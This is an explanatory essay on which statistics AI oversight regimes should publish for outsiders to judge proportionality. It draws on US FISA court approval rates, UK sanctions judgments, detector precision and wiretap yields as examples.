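# What an AI oversight regime should publish so outsiders can check its proportionality

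## What oversight regimes decide and what proportionality requires

An oversight regime is the set of rules and bodies that govern how restrictive measures are requested, taken, reviewed or reported. Courts that authorise wiretaps, ministries that freeze assets and company teams that ban accounts all belong to such regimes. Governments and companies now run such regimes for artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them publish statistics. Proportionality requires that a restrictive measure serve a legitimate aim, help achieve it, be the least restrictive effective means, and do no more harm than good. Whether outsiders can check proportionality from published statistics depends a good deal on which statistics are published.

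An approval rate, meaning requests granted divided by requests counted, doesn't show how carefully a review body examines requests. Suppose a body counted 1,000 requests last year and granted 990, a rate of 99%. Officials may have drafted 1,400 requests and dropped 400 weak ones on the advice of the body's lawyers before they were counted, and the body may then have narrowed 300 of the 990 it granted. Or officials may have filed whatever they liked, and a judge may have approved everything with little scrutiny, except for ten forms that were missing a page. The approval rate is the same in both cases. Critics and defenders of the US surveillance court have argued for years over a similar figure.

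The same difficulty arises in AI regimes. Under incident reporting, a developer or operator must tell an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it, and the authority may then investigate or order changes. Under takedown, a company removes content or bans accounts, either under its own rules or at a government's request. Licensing and release restrictions require a developer to get an authority's approval before releasing or exporting a model, or allow the authority to have a model withdrawn.

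### The life of a case

In a hypothetical case, a national regulator learns that fraudsters are using a company's voice-cloning tool to phone pensioners in their grandchildren's voices. At this stage, when the regulator is assessing need, it can count complaints and losses. An official then drafts an order to switch the tool off for all 400,000 of its users in the country. If a colleague finds the evidence thin, the official may revise or drop the draft. This pre-filing screening does not appear in the statistics unless someone logs drafts as well as filings.

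The regime has to define what counts as one request, since an order against 400,000 accounts could count as one or as 400,000. It also helps to count emergencies separately. Under the EU rule on live facial recognition, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, police may start in urgent cases before requesting authorisation, as long as they request it within 24 hours.

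The reviewing panel can grant or refuse the request, or the official can withdraw it after questioning. The panel can also modify the request, granting it with a narrower scope or added conditions. Suppose the panel limits the order to ninety days and to the 60,000 users who have not verified their identity. A table with no category for modifications would count this as a grant, although the panel removed 85% of what the official wanted.

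Two more quantities arise when the company carries out the order. Reach is the number of people, accounts, items or models that a measure affects, including those nobody was targeting. Here it is 60,000 accounts, nearly all of them held by honest users. Yield is the share of measures that produce the result that justified them. To determine whether this order counts toward that share, the regulator would have to find out whether the fraudulent calls fell.

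A regime can also record how many of the people affected received notice, how soon they received it, and whether it included reasons. Timing matters legally too. In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop dealing with an Iranian bank, and gave the bank no warning. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), six of the nine judges held that the bank should have had the chance to respond before the order was made.

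An oversight regime should publish how many people appealed, how many appeals were decided on their merits, how many of those overturned the first decision, and how long the appeals took. The UK Supreme Court case *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) shows why a total alone is not enough. The foreign secretary froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, in March 2022 under sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The statute required Shvidler to ask the minister to lift the freeze before going to court, and the court then reviewed the minister's decision to keep the freeze rather than the original decision to impose it. In November 2022 the government kept the freeze but rewrote its reasons, no longer relying on Shvidler's shares in a mining company. He lost his final appeal in July 2025. An annual table would show one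 appeal and no reversal, but not the changed reasons or the three years and four months between the freeze and the final judgment.

The last stage is later review, when someone checks whether a measure is still needed. The regime can count how many measures it reviewed and how many it then renewed, narrowed or ended. British sanctions law used to require ministers to review each asset freeze every three years. Parliament repealed that duty in 2022, which removed a routine source of these counts.

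### The four steps and the evidence for each

Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, a lecture given as president of the UK Supreme Court, traced the modern legal doctrine of proportionality to German administrative law, and the four-part British test to *R v Oakes*, a Canadian judgment of 1986. The legal scholar Barak (2012), in *The nature and function of proportionality*, listed the same four parts as proper purpose, rational connection, necessary means, and a proper relation between the benefit gained and the harm to the right. Plainer names for them are legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. The government bears the burden of proof. *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's official guide to the Canadian case law, adds that the standard is the balance of probabilities and that courts generally want cogent evidence.

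Figures help least with the first step, legitimate aim, because counting can hardly settle whether an aim is important enough to justify limiting a right. But every later figure depends on how precisely the regime has stated its aim. A regulator whose declared purpose is "safety" can call almost any outcome a success, which it could not do if the purpose were fewer impersonation calls. Canadian courts distrust abstract objectives for a similar reason, and they do not let a government substitute a new purpose later. British courts accept late reasons more readily. In *Shvidler*, the majority judged the freeze on the grounds and evidence that ministers had put forward by the time of the hearing. An outsider who wants to measure yield is better off using the purpose the regime recorded when it made the decision.

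Yield is the natural evidence for suitability, the requirement that the measure help achieve its aim. According to Department of Justice Canada, the government need only show that it is "reasonable to suppose" the limit may further the goal, and it is enough if some applications of a law do so. A regime with a 5% yield would therefore not necessarily lose in court, though the figure would be embarrassing.

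Necessity is harder to quantify. Canadian courts expect governments to show whether they considered narrower measures and why they rejected them. The courts allow some latitude, however. Simon Fraser University's *The Oakes Test* notes that, months after *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada loosened "as little as possible" to allow a reasonable margin. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) supports that latitude by quoting the American judge Harry Blackmun, who thought a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" not to come up with something a little less drastic in almost any situation. The existence of a milder option therefore proves little. The number of files in which the official recorded a specific alternative and a reason for rejecting it is more informative, as is how often the reviewer imposed an alternative anyway. In the voice-cloning case, the panel identified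 an alternative that the official had missed, which was to cover only the 60,000 unverified accounts.

The evidence for balance is a measure's reach and harm, set against its benefit. Reed cites the Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, who explained that the law needs this step because the first three look at a measure from the side of its purpose, and only the fourth takes full account of what it does to people. A report must therefore give the severity and duration of the harm as well as the number of people affected. The order against Shvidler named one man, but Lord Leggatt, who dissented, pointed out that someone under such a freeze commits a crime by using their own money even to buy food, unless the Treasury grants a licence. By number of people alone, that order would rank far below a one-day suspension of 60,000 accounts.

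### Legality, accuracy and the two kinds of error

A court can find a measure unlawful without considering whether it is proportionate. In *Craig*, an extradition case that Reed describes, the US government wanted a man for trial on alleged securities fraud. The British government had unlawfully failed to bring into force provisions enacted by Parliament that bear on where such a trial should take place. The extradition proceedings were therefore not in accordance with the law, and the man won his appeal. How well extradition would have served justice did not affect the outcome. Nor does legal authority make a measure proportionate. As Barak (2012) writes in *Proper purpose*, "Legality does not equal legitimacy". A count of measures that had a valid legal basis therefore does not show how many were proportionate.

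Accuracy is also distinct from proportionality. By the time *Shvidler* reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the government had correctly identified Mr Shvidler as meeting the criteria for sanctions. He had been a director of a mining company with a Russian subsidiary and had links to a man already under sanctions. The parties disputed only whether freezing his assets worldwide was justified.

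Accuracy still matters to proportionality, because mistakes increase the harm a measure does and reduce its benefit. A reviewer can grant a request that should have been refused or refuse one that should have been granted. Who is harmed depends on the request. If an official asks to suspend an account, wrongly granting the request harms the account's owner. If a developer asks for a licence, wrongly granting it may expose the public to a dangerous model, while wrongly refusing it harms the developer.

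Many measures begin with an automated system that flags cases, where the arithmetic is less intuitive. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to fraudsters, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest accounts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

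Recall is the share of all true cases that the system flagged: 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Most of the gap between them comes from the base rate, the share of true cases in the whole population, which is 0.1% here. If 10,000 of the accounts were fraudulent instead of 100, the same detector would have a precision of about 91%. The company could truthfully say that its detector classifies 99% of accounts correctly, but a detector that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99.9%.

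If an official asks to suspend all 1,089 flagged accounts, the panel will make 999 wrongful grants if it approves every request, or 90 wrongful refusals if it rejects every one. The ten fraudsters the detector missed never come before the panel, so approval and appeal figures cannot include them. Recall therefore stays unknown until somebody examines unflagged accounts.

Low precision does not settle whether a system is proportionate either. Under an EU scheme, computers screen airline booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The European Commission's assessment found that five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis were false matches, a precision of about 17%. The campaign group EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, considered this ample evidence that the screening is unsuited to its purpose. The EU's highest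 court accepted some margin of error because people check the matches by hand. EDRi fairly objects that the court set no minimum for precision. But whether 17% is acceptable also depends on whether a flag leads to an official reading a file or to an arrest, so the consequence should be published alongside the figure.

### Why figures refute more easily than they prove

A measure is proportionate only if it passes all four steps, so one clear failure is enough to refute a claim of proportionality. If a regime has suspended 60,000 accounts a year for five years and scam calls have not fallen, a reader has good grounds to doubt suitability, whatever is in the other columns. Proving proportionality would take far more evidence, because it requires showing that no milder measure would have worked about as well. A table of the regime's actions does not cover the alternatives it could have tried.

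In *Bank Mellat*, five of the nine judges found a Treasury direction disproportionate because the risk that the bank might help finance Iran's nuclear programme was no different from the risk at comparable banks, which the Treasury had left alone. An annual return would have shown only one direction, made under statute and put to Parliament for approval, and it would have looked faultless. The return would not have included the number of similar cases in which no measure was taken, which outsiders would have needed to make the judges' comparison.

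Evidence that a measure is disproportionate also has limits. A measure that deters people may produce few arrests or seizures because it works, so a low yield is weaker evidence against a deterrent than against a search. One cruel result also doesn't prove that a general rule is disproportionate. Reed cites European case law under which a state may adopt rules for pre-defined situations even if they produce hard cases.

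The fourth step would leave room for disagreement even if every figure were public and correct. The *Shvidler* majority described the rights of the individual and the interests of the community as "incommensurate values", meaning that they share no unit of measurement. Lord Leggatt went further and rejected the image of scales, because he saw "no common metric" on which a large enough public benefit could outweigh a wrong done to one person. He also warned that courts fail in their duty if they "simply rubber-stamp" what ministers assert. The other four judges upheld the freeze on the same evidence. In *Bank Mellat*, four of the nine judges thought the Treasury's order proportionate, largely because they gave ministers more latitude on national security.

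Reed defends the four-step structure on the modest ground that it makes such value judgements more explicit. It seems to do the same for readers of statistics. Someone who accepts the evidence on what a measure achieves and on the alternatives, but thinks it does too much harm, can say so. Courts seldom rest a case on that objection alone. Department of Justice Canada knows of only one measure, in *R v K.R.J.*, that satisfied the Supreme Court of Canada on aim, suitability and necessity but failed at the balancing step.

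## What approval rates show: the record of the US surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may wiretap people they suspect of acting for a foreign power, or search their property. Congress created it with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), and the government has reported the court's approvals and refusals for every year since 1979. The court refuses almost no applications, and people have argued at length over what that shows.

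### How an application reaches a judge

The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts for terms of up to seven years, and each week one of them is on duty in Washington. Hearings are one-sided (*ex parte*). Only government lawyers file applications, and the person whose phone would be tapped doesn't know about them, so the judge depends on the facts the government supplies. In December 2019, the court ordered the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate, according to an index of court documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

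In two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described how the judges and the government interact. Except in emergencies and a few other cases, the government must send a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The proposed application is near-final and lacks only the signatures of senior officials. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it against the statute, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the duty judge. The lawyer may suggest adding facts, shortening the surveillance, or having the agency report back on what it does. The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes to the government.

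The government can then add information, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes, or drop the request. It files a final, signed application only if it decides to go ahead, and the judge formally rules only after that. By then the government usually knows what the ruling will be.

### Twelve refusals in thirty-five years

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, has collected the court's yearly figures in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. The applications from 1979 to 2013 total 35,333. The court refused twelve of them (0.03%) in whole or in part, and the table lists no refusals before 2003.

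These figures drew much more attention after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. One of the first was this court's order that the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records in bulk. That month, *A Rubber Stamp, Not A Court* (2013), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, described the rejection rate as "so insanely low" that the process might only simulate oversight. It quoted Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, who called faith in the court "dramatically misplaced". One of her reasons, unrelated to the rate, was her view that courts had already weakened constitutional protection against searches in ordinary police cases and that national security cases were probably worse.

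The yearly figures are also less reliable than they look. In 2000 the government filed 1,005 applications and the court approved 1,012, a rate of over 100%, because nine of the approvals were for applications filed in 1999. In 1997 the court declined to approve one application as drafted and let the government amend it. The government moved to withdraw the case instead, and the table records no refusal for that year. In 2002 the court narrowed two applications. The government appealed, treating these decisions as partial denials, and the appeal court reversed them. The table still lists 1,228 applications, 1,228 approvals, no modifications and no refusals for 2002.

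The count of refusals has problems too. The court refused four applications in 2003 but approved one of them later the same day, after the government had amended the orders. The statistics count that application as both a refusal and an approval, according to the notes to an earlier version of the table, EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*. Because the total is only twelve refusals in 35,333 applications, even a handful of such cases matters a good deal to the refusal count.

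### Judge Walton's reply

Walton replied to critics that the official statistics cover only final applications. They leave out the many applications that the government changed or abandoned beforehand, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. The court had just begun to count these changes, and Walton reported the first results in October 2013. From July to September, the court's questions or action had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. These were changes to the information the government provided or to the powers the court granted, and did not include typing corrections. The official figures for 2013 show modifications to 34 of 1,588 surveillance applications, or about 2%.

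The 24.4%, however, combines changes to the information the government provided with changes to the surveillance itself. If the government adds a paragraph explaining why it thinks a suspect uses a certain phone, the surveillance may go ahead exactly as planned. If the judge strikes out half the phones on the list, fewer people lose their privacy. Walton did not say how many changes were of each kind. He also conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". He believed the three months he measured were typical, but they came just after the Snowden disclosures, when the court had good reason to be careful and to record that it had been.

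The computer security scholar Herb Lin, writing from outside the process, reached a similar view in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (2015). He suspected that neither side's story was entirely true. He thought officials would naturally try out draft applications on the court's staff first, because refusals would probably count against them in performance reviews. After a reader pointed him to Walton's letter, Lin added that critics could still object to 76% of applications going through unchanged, but that 76% was far below 99%.

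### Clarke's argument from selection

The legal scholar Conor Clarke made a more basic objection to using the rate at all. His *Stanford Law Review Online* essay, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, used slightly different totals of 33,900 requests and eleven denials from 1979 to 2012. Clarke argued that these requests are not a fair sample of the surveillance that officials would like to carry out. An application takes time, and losing one is embarrassing for lawyers who will face the same judges again. Someone who expects to lose an ordinary lawsuit can settle, but these officials have nobody to settle with, so they don't file when they expect to lose. If filing takes time and risks embarrassment, and applicants can predict the ruling, nearly every application they file will succeed.

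Government lawyers can predict this court's rulings unusually well because they have filed tens of thousands of applications and its staff tell them the judge's view before they commit to a request. Clarke thinks this preview may explain why the approval rate is so close to 100%. It lets lawyers revise a doubtful request until approval is almost certain, or drop it. Without the preview, they would presumably file some requests with an 80% or 90% chance of success and lose a few.

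Clarke then checked whether other one-sided proceedings had similar rates. Between 1968 and 2012, judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let police search a place and tell the owner later. The rates were lower for temporary restraining orders against domestic abuse in Connecticut (90%) and for requests that the US patent office re-examine a patent (92%). These arguably fit the theory better than Clarke claimed, because someone who seeks a restraining order has usually not filed hundreds of them before and presumably has no court lawyer to call in advance.

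The comparison with wiretaps also casts doubt on two other claims about the court. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, attributed its approvals to FISA's low standard of proof. Clarke replied that judges should then approve criminal wiretaps less often, because the government has to meet a higher standard for them, but that they don't. The law professor Theodore Ruger wrote in 2007 that the government's success rate was "unparalleled in any other American court", but the wiretap figures contradict this.

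A critic can answer that the judges who approve criminal wiretaps are rubber stamps as well. Clarke finds this credible, but thinks it is a complaint about one-sided hearings in general. He adds that the two systems may differ, because prosecutors usually present wiretap evidence at a trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. A bad approval therefore has some chance of coming to light. The statute also lets defendants ask a judge to exclude FISA evidence, so Clarke overstates the difference when he writes that this does not happen. But the judge normally reviews the FISA application in private, so the defence usually has to argue without seeing it. The Federation of American Scientists lists a 2010 case, *United States v. Kashmiri*, in which a court rejected a motion to release FISA materials.

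Clarke's theory does little to defend the court, though. It predicts an approval rate near 100% for any reviewer whose rulings applicants can predict, and a lax reviewer can be as predictable as a strict one. The rate may therefore reflect how well applicants know the reviewer more than how closely the reviewer reads their applications. Clarke expected the rate to hardly change even if Congress let an outside advocate argue in important cases. Congress provided for outside advisers in 2015, and in 2025 the court still approved every final application for electronic surveillance.

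### Two counts of the same year

The same 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, also produced a second set of statistics. It requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish figures each year, which appear in the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. These include the number of applications under each section of the surveillance statute and how many the court granted, modified or denied. The Justice Department still counts only final applications. The courts' office also counts as a denial any proposed application that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not grant it as drafted. It counts a modification if the court's assessment of a draft led to a substantive change in the proposed order.

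The Department of Justice (2026) gave both sets of figures for 2025 in a letter to Congress. By its own count, the government filed 254 final applications, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight. By the courts' count, there were 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical search. The court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It therefore changed or stopped 100 of the 257, or 39%. The difference between 257 and 254 equals the three full denials, which suggests that the government never filed those three in final form. A reader can get at least five approval rates out of these figures:

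| Applications counted | What counts as approval | Approval rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final, electronic surveillance | Any grant | 250 of 250 (100%) |
| Final, electronic surveillance | Grant without modification | 242 of 250 (97%) |
| Proposed, surveillance or search | Any grant, even a partial one | 254 of 257 (99%) |
| Proposed, surveillance or search | Grant with or without modification, but no partial denial | 239 of 257 (93%) |
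| Proposed, surveillance or search | Grant as first proposed | 157 of 257 (61%) |

The contrast is starker for business records, although the government filed only three final applications for them in 2025. The Justice Department reported that the court modified none of them, while the courts' office reported that the court modified all three.

The 39% overstates how much surveillance the court prevented, because it includes applications that the court approved with changes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gives four examples of a substantive modification: a new reporting requirement, a changed description of the target or the phone line, different minimisation procedures (the rules on what an agency may keep and share about Americans), and a shorter duration. According to a blog post on the 2017 figures, emptywheel's *The FISA Court Accepted 9% Fewer Combined Applications Last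 Year* (2018), modifications usually mean extra reporting or minimisation. With those changes, the agency can still watch the person it wanted to watch. The office separately counts partial denials, in which the court approved some targets, places or methods and refused others. In 2025, the court partly or fully denied only 18 applications, or 7%.

The court's record on business records before 2015 shows that a modified order can still allow very broad surveillance. EPIC (2014) reported that the court had modified 141 of the 178 business-records orders it granted in 2013. EPIC took this as a sign that the government was asking for too much, though it could also be a sign of a demanding court. EPIC also pointed out that the court had approved the bulk collection of phone records under a modified order, so even this far-reaching programme would have raised the court's modification rate. In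 2014 the court modified only four of 170 applications.

The office's count of modifications also excludes cases where a judge's questions lead the government to add facts to an application but the proposed order stays the same. Walton's 24.4% included such cases. The newer figure therefore probably understates how often the court improves applications, though readers may easily overestimate how much surveillance the court prevents.

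Journalists have sometimes mixed the two counts. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, after rejecting only 21 in the previous four decades or so. Most of those decades predate the newer count, which includes applications that the government dropped on the court's advice, so some of the apparent increase came from the change of method.

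### Why Judge Boasberg said 20%

In March 2026 James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, told a privacy conference in Washington that the court was not a rubber stamp. He said that "about 20 percent" of applications had to be modified before the court approved them (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). That is about half of the 39% for 2025. The courts' figures since 2016 help to explain the gap. The rows to 2023 come from EPIC's table, and the last two come from the courts' office and the Justice Department's letter.

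| Year | Applications for surveillance or search | Modified | Denied in part or in full | Share changed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 310 | 34 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 | 67 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 53 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 | 34 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 | 23 | 31% |
| 2022 | 358 | 87 | 23 | 31% |
| 2023 | 363 | 78 | 14 | 25% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 26% |
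| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | 39% |

Boasberg did not specify a year. The Federation of American Scientists dates the courts' report for 2025 to April 2026, after he spoke, so the latest published figures at the time were for 2024. That year the court modified 64 of 308 applications, or 21%. If he meant the 2024 figure, there are two reasons it is 18 points lower than the 39% for 2025. He counted only modifications, while the 39% also includes denials, which add seven points. Modifications also rose from 21% of applications in 2024 to 32% in 2025, which adds the other eleven.

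Neither count shows the cause of that rise. The judges may have become stricter, the government's drafts may have got worse, or a larger share of the applications may have been difficult. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths since 2016, so the mix of cases could well have changed.

### Two regimes with the same rate

In a hypothetical example, officials in two regimes each consider filing 1,000 requests in a year. In each regime, 300 of the requests are weak, meaning that a careful reviewer should refuse them. In regime A, the agency's lawyers drop 290 of the weak requests before filing, and the court stops nine of the remaining ten. In regime B, the agency files all 1,000 requests and the court stops ten.

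| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests considered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weak requests among them | 300 | 300 |
| Weak requests dropped before filing | 290 | 0 |
| Requests filed | 710 | 1,000 |
| Weak requests the court stopped | 9 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Weak requests granted | 1 | 290 |

The two approval rates are almost the same, but the court in regime B grants 290 times as many weak requests. If a court refuses only weak requests, its refusal rate is the share of filed requests that are weak multiplied by the share of weak requests that it refuses. That is 1.4% times 90% in regime A and 30% times 3.3% in regime B, or about 1% in both. A reader who knows only the refusal rate cannot work out either of those two shares.

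The approval rate also does not show whether the court or the agency's lawyers are screening out weak requests. If the court in regime A approved everything, its rate would rise to 100%, yet only ten weak requests would get through, because the lawyers would screen out nearly all the others. They might not keep doing so, since they may be careful mainly because they expect the court to be. Clarke's account of the surveillance court resembles regime A, while the court's critics suspect something closer to regime B. The 2025 figures rule out the crudest version of the critics' view, that the judges approve every application, but they do not show how many weak applications the court granted.

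### Criminal wiretaps and the British double lock

The figures for ordinary criminal wiretaps are just as lopsided. Walton noted that judges had declined to authorise only five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012, and according to The Washington Times (2016) they denied none of the 4,148 requests made in 2015. The denominator also depends on whether extensions are counted separately. A criminal wiretap order lasts at most 30 days, but a judge can extend it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,242 extensions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before. One federal wiretap in a drugs case ran for 330 days after ten extensions, so it could count as one approval or eleven.

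The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts received no matching data from prosecutors for 249 of the wiretaps that federal judges reported authorising in the 2025 statistics, and for 80 of those that state judges reported. A report that gives an approval rate should also give the number of cases with missing data.

Britain uses two reviewers, a system known as the double lock. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister first decides whether an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews that decision. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can usually ask the head commissioner to decide. The judges' approval rate on its own is even harder to interpret here, because it covers only requests that a minister has already accepted. Suppose ministers refuse 40 of 1,000 requests and the commissioners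 refuse five of the remaining 960. The commissioners' approval rate is 99.5%, although 4.5% of all requests were refused. If ministers had approved all 1,000 and the commissioners had refused the same five, the commissioners' rate would still be 99.5%. A useful report would give the number of refusals and changes at each stage, and how often the head commissioner overruled a colleague.

### What to publish besides the rate

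Counting drafts would be an improvement, but agencies could manipulate the count. In the example above, an outsider would see that regime A's lawyers dropped 290 drafts and regime B's dropped none. Once the figure mattered, the agency in regime B could write, log and drop 290 hopeless drafts. Its table would then look much like regime A's, and the 290 weak requests it actually wanted would still go through. An agency that wanted to appear competent could instead lower its count by settling everything by phone before anyone opened a file.

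The surveillance court's seven-day rule suggests a partial remedy. The reviewer's staff could number every proposed request on the day it arrives, and the annual report could list each number as granted, changed, refused, withdrawn or pending. An agency that padded the count with hopeless drafts would soon draw complaints from the reviewer's lawyers, who would have to read them. The report would still omit requests that the agency's own lawyers stopped, and somebody independent would have to sample the agency's files to count those.

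An oversight regime should publish more than the total number of withdrawn requests. The courts' office counts an abandoned draft only if the government gave up after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. If an official expects a refusal and withdraws the draft a day earlier, the figures omit it. Agencies could also label awkward withdrawals as operational decisions. It would be safer to publish how many requests the agency withdrew after the reviewer's first question, whatever reason it gave, because that count depends only on the dates of the question and the withdrawal.

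A resubmitted application should keep its original number. In 2004 the government withdrew three surveillance applications before the court ruled, then resubmitted one of them, which the court approved as a new application. The yearly total therefore included the same application twice, once as a withdrawal and once as an approval. With a permanent number, it would have appeared as one application that was withdrawn, resubmitted and then approved.

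A report should at least separate modifications into clerical corrections, added facts, new conditions on reporting or handling, and cuts in scope or duration. Cuts matter most for proportionality because they bear directly on necessity. But an agency can cheat by asking for too much. An official who wants 90 days of surveillance can request 180 and accept a cut to 90. The agency gets what it wanted and the reviewer gets a modification to show the public, so neither has much reason to object. Publishing the number of targets and days requested, granted and used would make padded requests easier to spot. If requests grew longer each year while the average grant stayed at 90 days, readers would have good reason to suspect padding.

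Someone also has to decide which changes count as substantive, and a review body under public criticism will be tempted to count too many. A second person could classify a sample of the changes without seeing the first person's answers. The body could then publish how often the two agreed, which would give readers some idea of how much Walton's "judgment call" affects the total.

Differences between reviewers can be informative when cases are assigned roughly at random, as they are under a weekly duty rota. If one judge changes 50% of applications and another 10%, the cases are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The criminal wiretap statistics offer a partial precedent, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a table called "Intercept Orders Issued by Judges". But a count of orders shows only workload, and outsiders would also need each judge's refusals and changes.

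Such a table could show only a limited amount about the surveillance court, because each judge handles few applications. If the 257 applications of 2025 had been divided evenly among eleven judges, each would have had about 23. With an average of 39% changed or stopped, chance alone could easily move one judge's figure by 20 points in either direction. Pooling the 1,677 applications from 2021 to 2025 would reduce that margin to about seven points, though some judges leave the court during any five-year period. An agency could also distort the comparison by holding back difficult requests until a lenient judge was on duty, so the report should show whether the number and type of requests vary with the judge on duty. Similar figures across judges would prove little by themselves, because eleven equally lax judges would also have similar figures.

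The most direct evidence would come from planted test requests. An independent inspector would write fictitious requests with known flaws, such as a missing fact or a needlessly wide scope, mix them with real ones, and publish the share the reviewer catches. The inspector should also plant some sound requests, since a reviewer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Even a small test could distinguish the two regimes. Suppose the inspector plants 30 flawed requests in each, and the court catches 27 in regime A and one in regime B. An outsider can then estimate how many weak requests were filed by dividing the number of real requests refused by the share of planted requests caught. In regime A, nine divided by 0.9 gives ten weak requests filed, of which one was granted. In regime B, ten divided by 0.033 gives about 300 filed, of which 290 were granted. These estimates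 are rough with only 30 tests per regime. But even at the ends of the usual 95% margins of error that bring the two results closest together, the court would have granted about three weak requests in regime A and about 50 in regime B.

This calculation works only if the planted requests are about as hard to catch as real weak ones. An inspector who wanted good results could plant crude errors, and a friendly colleague could warn the reviewers when a test was coming. Publishing the old tests after a year or two would let outsiders judge how difficult they were. Testing a court this way is also harder because senior officials have to sign FISA applications, and they could hardly sign invented facts. The inspector could plant the flaws in unsigned drafts instead, though that would test the court's lawyers more than its judges. An AI regulator could run these tests more easily. Its inspector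 could open a few dozen harmless accounts, send the reviewing panel a badly argued request to suspend them, and see whether the panel approved it.

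## How many people a measure reaches and what it finds

A court can issue fewer orders and still put more people under surveillance. In 2025 the US surveillance court issued 278 orders of the kind that require probable cause, 19% fewer than in 2024, but the estimated number of targets rose from 602 to 606. These figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. One order can name several targets, and the office counts each target once, however many orders name it. The target estimates don't include people who only phone or email a target.

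Two ratios make it easier to use yield as evidence of suitability and reach as evidence of balance:

- Hits per measure = results found ÷ measures taken
- People affected per hit = people reached ÷ results found

A hit is whatever result justified the measure, such as an arrest. Suppose police search 200 cars carrying 500 people and find drugs in 20 of the cars. The search produces 0.1 hits per measure and affects 25 people per hit. Because each car counts as at most one hit, the number of hits per measure is also the yield, 10%. If police searched 200 full minibuses and found drugs in 20, the yield would still be 10%, but the search would affect far more people per hit.

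### Arrests and convictions from criminal wiretaps

For each wiretap order, the U.S. Code requires prosecutors to report the approval and also roughly how many people they overheard, how often the communications were and were not incriminating, what the work cost, and how many arrests and trials followed. Few surveillance regimes have published so much for so long. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) gives the latest totals, and its *Wiretap Report 2024* gives those for the year before.

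| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised | 2,297 | 1,735 |
| People arrested | 5,463 | 5,633 |
| People convicted | 717 | 503 |
| Average cost per wiretap | $80,730 | $92,963 |
| Arrests per wiretap | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Convictions per wiretap | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Arrests per wiretap rose by more than a third from 2024 to 2025, partly because fewer wiretaps were missing a prosecutor's report. Prosecutors had filed no report for 558 of the 2024 wiretaps and 329 of the 2025 ones, and the ratio counts those wiretaps as having led to no arrests. Without them, it rose from 3.1 to 4.0, or by a little over a quarter.

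An average of three or four arrests per wiretap also does not show the yield, because a few wiretaps could account for most of the arrests. In 2024, one judicial circuit in Florida reported 699 arrests and 281 convictions from a state wiretap. Those convictions were 39% of wiretap convictions nationwide that year, and they account for the 57% rise in convictions in 2024 and the 30% fall in 2025. Without them, the 2024 total would have been 436, slightly below the year before. To work out the yield, a reader needs the number of wiretaps that led to at least one arrest, which the headline totals do not include.

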